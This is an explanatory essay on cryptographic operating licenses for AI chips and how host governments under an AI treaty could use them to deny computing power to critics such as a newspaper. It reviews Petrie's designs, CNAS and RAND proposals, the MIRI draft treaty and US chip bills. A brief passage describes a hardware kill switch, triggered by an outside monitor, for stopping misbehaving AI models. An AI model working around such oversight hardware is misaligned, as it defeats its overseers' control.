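# National control of AI chip licenses and the selective denial of computing power

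## AI chips, operating licenses and the governments that might issue them

An operating license for an AI chip is a cryptographically signed message that the chip needs at regular intervals to keep working. If the license expires and no new one arrives, the chip stops or runs with restrictions. American think tanks proposed the idea in 2024, mainly as a way to enforce export rules. It also appeals to people who design international agreements on AI, because a treaty that limits what anyone may do with AI needs a way to stop those who break it.

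A treaty could have an international body issue the licenses, or it could let each national government license the chips on its own territory. National licensing is simpler, but it would let a government shut down a hostile newspaper by the same method it uses against a reckless AI laboratory, and describe both decisions as treaty enforcement.

### Why governments look to chips

Compute is the computing power that people use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is a convenient point of control. Anyone who has an AI system's training data, algorithms or trained model can copy them and send them abroad at almost no cost, because they are information, but a chip is a physical object that a state can stop at a port before it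 reaches a buyer.

The most capable systems also need thousands of these expensive chips, wired together in a data center whose size and power use make it hard to hide. Chips can be counted, and an official who knows how many a company owns and how fast they run can estimate what the company is able to train. According to Sastry and colleagues, a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon). One manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If those few firms built a requirement into their products, it would reach nearly every buyer of advanced chips in the world.

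In practice, chips get past export controls. CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Export controls work at the border, and the exporting state has little control over a chip once it has crossed. A license inside the chip would restore some of that control.

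This reasoning applies whatever the control is for, so a state that can keep chips from a careless developer can keep them from anyone. The exposure extends beyond the laboratories that train large models, because running a finished model at scale also takes chips, and plenty of ordinary organizations now do that or rent from someone who does. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, and ask for "substantive and procedural safeguards" on whatever controls remain. The nineteen authors differed widely over which of the mechanisms they described, if any, would be desirable.

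### What an operating license is

The term "operating license" is used here as in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's design, every high-performance data-center chip would contain a hardened security module that checks whether the chip has up-to-date firmware (its built-in software) and, where the rules require one, an up-to-date operating license. If the check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. CNAS likens the license to the product key that unlocks commercial software, except that the license expires and the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew it. The module could also require a device-specific license, valid for only one identified chip.

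A signature distinguishes a real license from a forged one. The signing key is the secret number that lets its holder produce licenses a chip will accept. The keyholder can disable a chip at any distance by declining to renew its license, and the chip stops when the current license runs out. This takes very little effort and requires no shutdown command, though people who discuss remote disabling often picture one.

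The licensing authority decides which chips or operators receive licenses. It may sign the licenses itself or ask a separate keyholder to sign them. The host government is the government of the country where the chips are. Selective denial is the abuse of refusing, delaying or restricting licenses because of who the user is, for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

In a hypothetical case, a news company that often embarrasses its government runs a small data center, where AI systems transcribe interviews, translate foreign reports and search leaked documents. The government has joined a treaty on AI, and its technology ministry issues a license for each chip on the first of every month. In March the company publishes an account of the minister's property dealings. In April the ministry issues licenses on time to a rival paper it is on good terms with, but not to the company. It writes that it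 is reviewing the company's treaty declarations and cannot say how long this will take. The newsroom's systems are now down, without a police raid or a court order.

The ministry's letter might be honest, since enforcing the treaty would sometimes require reviewing a real suspicion. Newspaper readers could not easily tell an honest letter from a dishonest one.

### An idea from export control

CNAS's January 2024 report dealt with a different problem. US export controls on advanced chips were hard to enforce, smuggling had already begun, and broad restrictions hurt American firms. Controls built into the chips could be more precise. With operating licenses, the authorities could stop a chip from working if its owner had acquired it in breach of an export agreement or its user refused to take part in a legally required check. The report addressed its recommendations to the White House and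 American agencies, chiefly the Department of Commerce, and listed the enforcement of future international agreements among the "later applications."

In the same month, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. It describes a similar scheme called offline licensing, in which the license can reach the chip without a permanent network connection. The subtitle shows that the paper is about export controls, since it names the two categories of the US export-control list that cover high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them.

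Much of the technology already exists in milder forms. CNAS notes that hardware checks keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone and let Google verify remotely that its data-center chips are uncompromised, and that some commercial hardware already runs under operating licenses. The hard part is withstanding a wealthy attacker with physical access to the chip, which commercial versions seldom have to do. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. By December 2024, CNAS was using the wider term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for any function in data-center AI hardware that serves a security or governance purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists offline licensing among these mechanisms, still as an option for the future.

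Moving the idea from export control to a treaty changes who can deny computing power to whom. Under export control, the issuer and the user normally live in different countries. An American regulator or manufacturer renews the license, and the user is in a data center abroad. The user may fear pressure from Washington, but the user's own government cannot withhold the license. Under a treaty with national licensing, the issuer is the same state that runs the user's police, courts and tax office. The CNAS report rules out secret monitoring and hidden back doors and calls for chips that show evidence of tampering, to protect users from spying and the authority from cheating. These safeguards do not help a user who is refused a license by the legitimate issuer.

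CNAS also observes that once the security features are in the most powerful chips, governments can wait to activate them until new dangers appear. This flexibility is an advantage for an export agency. It matters more for treaties, because the capacity to stop chips could be in place years before anyone has settled who may use it and on what grounds.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No treaty in force delegates chip licensing to national governments. The closest equivalent is legislation before the US Congress, which concerns where chips are located.

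Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad, so that officials can verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The department would choose the mechanism. The candidates include facility inspections, company attestations, and a ping, a signal from the chip that reveals its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor,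 told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to fold the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into it, and Beijing denounced the step (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

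Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and that only Scott's approval had been outstanding. Bloomberg expected the bill's text within days. Passage looked likely, but none of the three measures was yet law.

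They would do different things:

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
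| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips |

The export licenses in the first row are older and more familiar than operating licenses. An export license permits a shipment and has little effect after the goods arrive, whereas a chip's owner must keep obtaining new operating licenses to continue using the chip.

An official can use a location check to find out where a chip is, but the check does not by itself stop the chip from running, whereas a license acts on the chip directly. If the chip is in the wrong country, the official still has to act, for example by sending an inspector or holding up the exporter's next shipment. The Chip Security Act applies to chips that go abroad and would leave the power with the exporting country, so it would not give a host government a way to control its own newspapers.

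But location tracking and operating licenses could be combined. A regulator could refuse to renew the license of any chip that failed to report its location, and CNAS proposed operating licenses partly for users who refuse verification. Tracking also gets owners used to chips that report to an outside party. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (young companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and uses server data and signal travel times to assess whether they are at authorized sites.

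### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia accepts tracking but has publicly rejected remote disabling. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that Nvidia chips have no kill switches and should not have them. The chips are used in medical scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic management systems as well as in AI data centers, and Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable them would be a single point of failure that hackers could find. The company cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency encryption chip designed to give the government access through a store of keys. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged confidence in the systems it was meant to secure. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be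 driving.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason for its position, because it has chips to sell in countries that would distrust an American off switch. Part of its argument does not apply to operating licenses. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, while the license in the CNAS report is a published condition that every buyer would know about. Its objection to single points of failure does apply, because an attacker who disabled the renewal service for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it.

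Of Nvidia's comparisons, the car whose dealer controls the parking brake comes closest to selective denial. The car and the brake both work as intended. The owner's problem is the dealer's judgment, which better engineering of the brake would not improve. Nvidia doesn't develop the comparison further and turns to the harm to American economic and security interests. If the dealer were a ministry and the driver a journalist, the comparison would raise a question about domestic politics.

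National control of AI chip licenses raises two questions. The first is what a host government could do with the power to license chips. This includes whom it could deny licenses to, how convincingly it could present a refusal as enforcement, and whether governments with comparable powers have behaved this way. The second is whether moving the signing keys abroad, into international hands, would prevent selective denial. Foreign keyholders would still need someone to tell them which data centers are complying with the treaty, and the host government is the obvious candidate.

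## How a chip license is issued, used up and refused

In the hypothetical case of the news company, the chips stopped in April because they had used up the allowance the ministry granted in March. In the most detailed designs, an operating license works like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. It gives the chip an allowance of computation, which the chip uses up as it works, and only the holder of the signing key can add more. Seemingly minor engineering choices determine how much time a user has after a refusal and whether the user can extend it.

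### One renewal, step by step

The researcher James Petrie has worked out the procedure at the level of circuits. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a cycle that runs as follows:

1. The chip produces a fresh random number, which cryptographers call a nonce.
2. The operator collects the number and sends it to the licensing authority. In an emergency a courier could carry it on a storage device.
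3. The authority decides whether to approve the request. If it does, it uses the signing key to produce a license for that number and no other.
4. The operator passes the license to the chip, which checks the signature against the number.
5. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. Each operation takes one from the allowance. At zero, the chip halts until a new license arrives.

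The signature depends on a pair of mathematically related keys. The authority keeps the signing key secret, and the manufacturer builds the public key into every chip. The authority uses the signing key to compute a signature for a particular message. A chip can use the public key to check that a signature fits its message, but nobody can use the public key to produce a signature. If the operator changes a single digit of the license, the signature no longer fits. The authority therefore doesn't have to trust the operator, the network or the courier. Taking a chip apart wouldn't reveal the signing key, because the chip doesn't contain it.

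The random number prevents an operator from reusing a license. The chip accepts a license only if it was issued for the number the chip has just produced, and the chip produces a different number at each renewal. Without this check, an operator could obtain one license and load it every month for years, because a license is a file and a copy carries the same valid signature.

An operator can't stockpile licenses, because nobody can sign a number that the chip has not yet produced. This closes a loophole for smugglers, but it also leaves honest users without a reserve if the authority turns hostile.

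### Petrie's two designs

Petrie's earlier design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), did allow a reserve of licenses. It was meant to be something a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. In this version the chip normally produces no random number. The regulator writes and signs a small file containing the chip's ID, a license ID and a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The chip checks that the file is meant for it and that the license ID is higher than any it has used before. It then records the license ID in protected memory and starts counting down the cycles. It can hold several licenses and load the next when one runs out.

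Petrie saw that owners might stockpile licenses to get through a period when regulators had stopped approving new ones. Petrie proposed that regulators demand proof that a chip had used its old licenses before they issued more.

The sample license in the 2024 paper allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use these up in just under eight days. Some chips could not use much shorter licenses, because their protected memory is scarce. Petrie guessed that current chips might have tens or hundreds of spare bits, and every license uses up at least one. With 100 spare bits and a working life of five years, each license would have to last 18 days on average. For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie suggested that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it starts.

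The 2025 design makes this fallback the main method and moves it from firmware into thousands of "security blocks" in the chip's circuits. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and counter, and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or data routing. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing its part and the chip's results become useless. The design uses thousands of blocks because owners may tamper physically with their chips, and thousands of separate checks are much harder to defeat than one. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion.

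Every block needs its own license, so the authority has to sign an enormous number of them. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of operation. The paper gives the total as 36 trillion licenses and the chance that a new 128-bit number matches an old one as about 10^-25. (The assumptions actually multiply out to 3.65 trillion, which makes a match rarer still.)

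A chip sends out roughly 10 kilobytes at each renewal. Petrie concedes that this may worry owners who have deliberately cut their data centers off from the internet. The worry is reasonable because random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an owner could not tell by inspection whether the chip was sending anything else. This would probably concern a newspaper that keeps leaked documents on its machines more than most owners.

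The designs also differ in where the public key sits. In 2024 Petrie put it in the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with a signed update. In the 2025 design it is part of the circuit and nobody can change it later. This guards against misconfiguration, but it also means that the choice of which signing key can issue valid licenses is fixed when the chip is made. If a government that the buyers trusted is replaced by one they don't, their chips will still accept licenses only from whoever then holds that key.

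### What exists so far

Neither design is in a commercial AI chip. In April 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment about a year. Based on Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already appeared to have the necessary security features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms and classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The 2025 design would take longer than a firmware update because manufacturers need years to design and produce new hardware, and buyers need more years to replace the hardware they own.

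Ansari gives remote disabling the same technical rating but a lower political one, "speculative," arguing that many states would refuse to give anyone else such leverage over them. National licensing would answer that objection because each state would hold the leverage over chips on its own territory.

The fleet-monitoring software that NVIDIA was developing in late 2025 reads data from the chips but cannot change how they run.

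Commercial software licensing comes closer. Nvidia sells software that divides a physical AI chip among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. According to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability and tries to get a license over the network. If it can't get one, the software reduces its performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. A chip built to Petrie's 2025 design differs in that it starts with no capability.

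Ansari and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cite another precedent, Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to switch on features in server processors they already had. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that the software support and documentation have disappeared and concludes that Intel has given the program up, so Ansari's description of it as commercially viable looks out of date. Even if the program ended because customers disliked paying twice for a processor, that would not show that licenses fail technically. The cryptography in Petrie's designs is ordinary, but nobody has demonstrated the whole system working on an AI chip whose owner wants to get around it.

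### Why the off-switch is a missing message

If an authority tried to stop a chip by sending it a signed order, an owner who expected the order could filter it out or disconnect the machine, because the owner controls the cables. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a license that lapses unless renewed is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner has no reason to block a renewal and can't forge one without the signing key. Petrie calls the arrangement a deadman's switch, after the lever that stops a train when the driver lets go.

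Stop commands still have their uses. Forzani's Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), presents a device that shuts down or slows a group of chips when it receives an authenticated trigger from an outside monitor. Forzani is concerned that software safeguards run in the same layer as the AI models they are supposed to constrain. A trigger can work well against a misbehaving model if the people who run the data center want it to get through, but the parties to a treaty can't count on that.

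This solves a problem for enforcement, but it also makes abuse easy to hide. An official can refuse a license by staying silent, without drafting an order, dating the decision or relying on a subordinate who might object. Whether the cause is a refusal, a backlog, a lost email or a broken server, the chip receives no valid license. The user can show the license from March, but it is much harder to show that the ministry refused one in April rather than not having got round to it. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar problem when they ask how a state could prove to other states what it has done with its licensing power. They note that a state can prove it issued a license by showing it, but that proving it issued none for a given chip is technically more difficult.

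Petrie says that nobody should be able to exploit the security blocks to stop legitimate use, but the dangers the 2025 paper lists for the signing key are theft, deletion and a cut connection. Deletion would permanently stop every chip that depended on the key, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Backups would not help a user if an authority with an intact key refused them a license. Requiring several parties to sign, which Petrie proposes as a protection against theft, might help that user.

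The 2025 paper does not cover who decides on license applications. Petrie also left this open in 2024, but thought it should probably not be the chip manufacturers. They would have a conflict of interest, because denying licenses could bring them bad publicity. A ministry that the applicant has just embarrassed also has a conflict of interest, which gives it a reason to deny the license.

### How quickly a cluster goes dark

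Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so at full use the chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in that time. A license of that size lasts 30 days at full use and 60 days at half use. (This treats the chip as having a single meter. It also assumes that the meter counts operations. A meter that counts clock cycles, as in the 2024 design, can keep running while the chip is switched on but idle, so light use would save less.)

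A licensing authority could stop signing licenses for a cluster of 2,000 such chips, all in full use. In one case, the operator renewed every license on the last possible day. In the other, the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month, so licenses for about 67 chips expire each day.

| Days since the last renewal | Chips running if all licenses expire together | Chips running if expiry dates are spread evenly |
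|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,933 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 1,533 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 29 | 2,000 | 67 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column makes the common expiry date look better than it is, because it assumes that the refusal came just after a renewal. If the authority decides to refuse the day before the licenses expire, the operator has one day left. With spread dates, the operator always has an average of 15 days left per chip, and learns of the refusal on the first day, when the first 67 chips stop.

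The better option depends on the work. A service that answers readers' questions or transcribes interviews can keep running more slowly on fewer chips. A training run that needs all 2,000 chips at once would fail on the first day unless the operator could reorganize it for a smaller number.

An operator who sees a refusal coming can also ration its remaining operations. The 2,000 chips are on average halfway through their licenses, so they have about 2.6 × 10^24 operations left in total. If the newsroom cut its work to what 200 chips can do and scheduled it carefully, those operations would last 150 days, which might be long enough to get a court to hear the case. Rationing would not extend a license with a fixed end date.

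The authority would presumably also choose the size of the allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves the right size open and notes that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that an operator who loses contact with the authority has time to restore it. With three-day licenses and staggered expiry dates, the cluster would lose 667 chips a day without renewals. A regulator who fears a dangerous training run will want short licenses, but long ones give the user some protection against both a broken cable and a hostile regulator.

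Some designs slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, the chip falls to 1 percent of its performance, so the cluster of 2,000 chips would do the work of 20. That might keep a small newsroom's transcription running, but it would put a company that sells computing power out of business.

These periods hold only if the power stays on. In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip's allowance is zero whenever it powers up, so an operator with 29 days left who loses power for a few seconds has to apply again for every chip. Staggering the expiry dates does not help, because an outage makes every chip in the cluster need renewal at once. In the 2024 design, a chip that loses power loses only the rest of its current license and loads the next one from its store.

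Data centers have batteries and generators for ordinary power failures, but operators also switch machines off to repair them. An operator whose licensing authority had stopped responding would have to put off every repair that needed a shutdown. If the power failed despite the backups, the 30 days would end immediately.

### One chip or every chip

To refuse a particular user, the authority has to know who is making the request. In the 2024 design this is automatic, because each license names its chip. The random number in the main 2025 design does not by itself identify anyone. But an authority that signed numbers from anonymous senders would also license smuggled chips, so in practice it would ask who they were. Petrie suggests that an application might state the owner, the location and the purpose of the work. Requiring these details makes sense for export control, but it would also give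 an official the information needed to single out a newspaper.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a device-specific license from the government of the place where the chip is meant to operate would give that government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. Petrie and colleagues likewise distinguish discretionary measures aimed at a particular device or user from rules that are the same for every chip, which cannot easily be used against one person.

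The authority could instead sign a single message that keeps every chip running. Letting that message lapse would stop the newsroom's chips, but also those of the banks, the rival paper and the ministry itself. Few governments would do that over a story about a minister's property.

The drawback of a license message valid for every chip is that it would also keep chips running that ought to stop. A government could hide chips from a treaty's inspectors and report them lost, and the inspectors might have no way to tell. *International Security Applications* calls this the "missing chips problem" and points out that other states could regain some confidence if they could verify that the missing chips were getting no licenses. That requires a separate license for each device.

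## What treaty proposals would hand to national authorities

If every chip needs its own license, someone must decide which chips get one. Researchers' treaty proposals, which Ansari places at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage," detail what chips must not do, but most are vaguer about who decides whether a given firm's chips may run.

### A license from the local government

*International Security Applications* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), Part III of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), comes closest to naming the local government. A FlexHEG relies on a security processor enclosed with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor can prove facts about what the chip has done, or block computations that break a rule.

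Aarne and Petrie doubt that rules built into every chip would be enough to stop misuse, although such rules would seem to prevent favoritism by treating all users alike. A chip can only examine a computation, and whether a computation is malicious often depends on what somebody does with the result. They give the example of using an AI model to find weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair the system or break into it. Stopping only the intruder requires a decision by someone with information about the user that the chip doesn't have.

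Local governments could make such decisions by issuing device-specific licenses, which Aarne and Petrie think could help prevent malicious use and the spread of chips to dangerous users. They warn that the licenses could be abused but don't describe how. Later in the paper, they suggest safeguards, such as accepting a license from any one of several major states.

The argument for discretion is also a reason to worry about it. If malicious and harmless users can't be told apart by what they compute, a newspaper can't clear itself by showing what its chips computed. The ministry can always reply that its suspicion rests on something else, and sometimes this will be true.

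### A national regulator or a treaty body

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button," a set of controls that would let authorities halt the training of very large AI models. One of the controls is offline licensing, in which a "central authority" would set each chip's allowance and issue the licenses. The paper gives a national regulator and a treaty body as examples of such an authority but doesn't choose between them.

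The choice between a treaty body and a national regulator matters a great deal to the user. A treaty body would have little reason to care about a minister's property dealings, but a national regulator may report to that minister.

The grounds for refusal are also loose. The authority could approve or deny renewals based on current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety protocols. It could refuse a chip moved to a prohibited jurisdiction or linked to a "disallowed actor." Al Ramiah and colleagues don't define a disallowed actor in their account of licensing, but their separate scheme for vetting cloud customers refers to the sanctions lists of the US Treasury and the UN Security Council. A national regulator might prefer its own list. It could also change a company's legal status by canceling the company's registration.

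Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewals could be automatic in normal conditions. This would help users because an official would have to intervene to stop a chip, and an intervention is easier to prove than a failure to renew.

Elsewhere the paper leans toward national control. It takes the nuclear treaties as a model partly because their rules are global while national governments help carry them out, and it proposes an export regime in which each country keeps its own enforcement power. If states built the pause button on that model, national regulators would probably issue many of the licenses.

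### The MIRI draft: moving the chips

The most detailed proposal makes little use of licenses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a fifteen-article treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe, possibly for decades, and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

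The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. The council would appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules.

Article V deals with the location of chips. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find, list and consolidate the clusters on its territory. (An appendix is more patient. It expects governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest.)

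Large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners, if inspectors can secure and monitor them. According to the appendix, clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would move into a manageable number of secure facilities. Their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already use chips remotely.

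Suppose the news company owns three standard servers with eight H100s each, which is one of the draft's examples of a covered cluster. It would have to move its chips into a monitored facility, most likely someone else's. It couldn't divide them between two offices to avoid this, because the draft forbids breaking up clusters to get under the limit. A company that owned only 16 from the start could keep them in its own office and run existing models on them without anyone's approval. This exemption would protect many small users, but the technical body can propose a lower limit, and Scher and colleagues mention that a limit of eight might become necessary.

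The host government chooses the facility, but the technical body can demand that the government use fewer sites. Inspectors must be able to reach every site, and the draft suggests a journey of no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It has no rule for how a government should allocate space, what owners should pay, or what happens if a facility turns a tenant away. The appendix also allows governments to buy chips outright or attract owners with subsidized electricity, but does not say who should qualify.

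This would let the government deny computing power selectively without using licenses. It could send the friendly newspaper's servers to a good commercial site and the hostile newspaper's to a state-owned one where the connection keeps failing. Disconnecting a cable in a building the ministry controls would be as effective as withholding a license.

### How the draft divides the decisions

Much of the authority in the draft is international. For a firm, the important decisions would fall as follows:

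| Decision | Who makes it under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Which facility houses a cluster | The host government; the technical body can require fewer sites |
| Whether chips may move to another site | The technical body, after 14 days' notice from the government |
| How inspectors monitor a facility | The technical body, subject to a veto by either council member |
| Whether a training run above 10^22 operations may start | American and Chinese inspectors, after the government has reported the run |
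| Whether to disable chips remotely, if they have that capability | The Executive Council |
| What penalties follow from forbidden research | A domestic agency |

Even where an international body decides, the request goes through the national government. If the news company wanted to move its servers to a better facility, its government would have to notify the technical body. If it wanted to train a translation model with more than 10^22 operations (about a week's work for 16 H100s), its government would have to report the run before the inspectors could approve it. A ministry could stop either plan by not filing the paperwork, in which case no request would reach the international body.

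Scher and colleagues rely on inspection because they don't trust restrictions enforced by current chips. They consider centralization the only feasible option at present, short of destroying existing chips. Based on estimates in the CNAS report, they think secure on-chip controls would take another two to five years to develop.

Licenses come up mainly in the notes on withdrawal from the treaty. Parties worried that a country might leave could build chips with locks that need continuing approval from several parties, so that the others could disable the chips of a state that left. The draft does not adopt this idea. Article VII lists remote deactivation among the possible methods of verification, but gives the power to the Executive Council, for cases where nobody can verify compliance. Unlike the FlexHEG license, which would come from a local government, this off-switch would be under foreign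 control for every country except the United States and China.

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based only on verification would add little to a government's power, since the chips would report on the computations they run without restricting them. The MIRI draft shows the limits of this argument, because inspectors must be able to reach the chips, and whoever decides where a firm keeps its chips already has power over the firm.

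### What a mistreated firm could appeal to

No article requires a government to treat firms equally. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but no article gives companies a right to that access.

Only states that are parties to the treaty can complain under Article XI. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The news company would need a foreign government to take up its case and say which obligation the host government had broken. This would be difficult, because the treaty obliges governments to prevent dangerous computing, and a government that stops too much computing has not obviously violated the treaty. Inspectors who found the company's servers switched off would have no reason to report it, because idle chips can't be used to train a superintelligence.

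The Executive Council also needs consensus to act. The draft makes no exception for a member that is the subject of a complaint, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Those two countries probably have most of the firms the treaty would affect.

The proposed treaty gives more protection to other people and in other situations. Article X protects whistleblowers who report hidden chips or forbidden training, along with their families. It makes retaliation against them a treaty violation and obliges parties to offer them asylum. Article XII permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against a state that is building superintelligence, but forbids parties to use such action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. Scher and colleagues evidently thought about pretexts between states, and they could have written a similar clause about domestic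 ones, such as a ban on a government using chip consolidation against its critics.

A firm might still have remedies under national law. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could use eminent domain to take private property for the program, and that the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owner. Compensation protects the value of the chips in a country whose courts can enforce it, but it would do less for a newspaper that needed its servers before an election.

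### MIRI's reply on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could use their plan's centralized infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply mainly that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence, and it might be impossible to remove them. A treaty, they argue, would give societies time to build institutions that could handle such power.

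This is a serious argument for a treaty. If superintelligence is as likely and as decisive as Scher and colleagues believe, a world where some newspapers are persecuted is better than a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or that several competing firms would share it, will give the argument less weight.

Someone who fully accepts this argument can still object to the draft's treatment of firms, because the argument only compares the treaty with no treaty. Assessing selective denial requires comparing the treaty with a version that adds a rule on equal treatment. The danger of superintelligence is a reason to leave out that rule only if the rule would weaken enforcement. It might do so if suspects used it to delay inspections, but Scher and colleagues don't argue this.

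They also say there are precedents, since the US government already conducts surveillance, controls exports and inspects nuclear facilities. They think multilateral controls, a narrow scope and transparency could reduce the risk of governments misusing any new powers.

The draft's narrow scope would help the news company most, because it bans large training runs and some research but lets firms keep using existing models. A ministry that wanted to stop the newspaper from transcribing interviews could not cite a ban on transcription. It would have to allege something else, such as an undeclared server or a secret training run, and outside experts could check some of those claims. However, Article VII also requires operators to switch off hardware when the technical body decides that nobody can verify its use. The draft doesn't reserve that decision for the technical body, so a government could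 announce that it was unable to verify what the newspaper's machines were doing and order them switched off.

The draft's multilateral controls are mainly meant to catch governments that hide chips or tolerate forbidden work. Its transparency rules send registers and inspection results to the technical body, which passes everything to Washington and Beijing, but no article requires a government to publish how it allocated space or whom it turned away. Scher and colleagues are right that safeguards of these kinds could reduce abuse, but the versions in their draft would do little about selective denial inside a member state.

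### A licensing treaty that already works this way

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a precedent for national licensing. Article 4B, added in 1997, requires each party to set up a licensing system for imports and exports of these chemicals. A government must report to the treaty's secretariat within three months of introducing its system. The secretariat circulates a list of the countries that have reported and passes it to a committee that reviews compliance.

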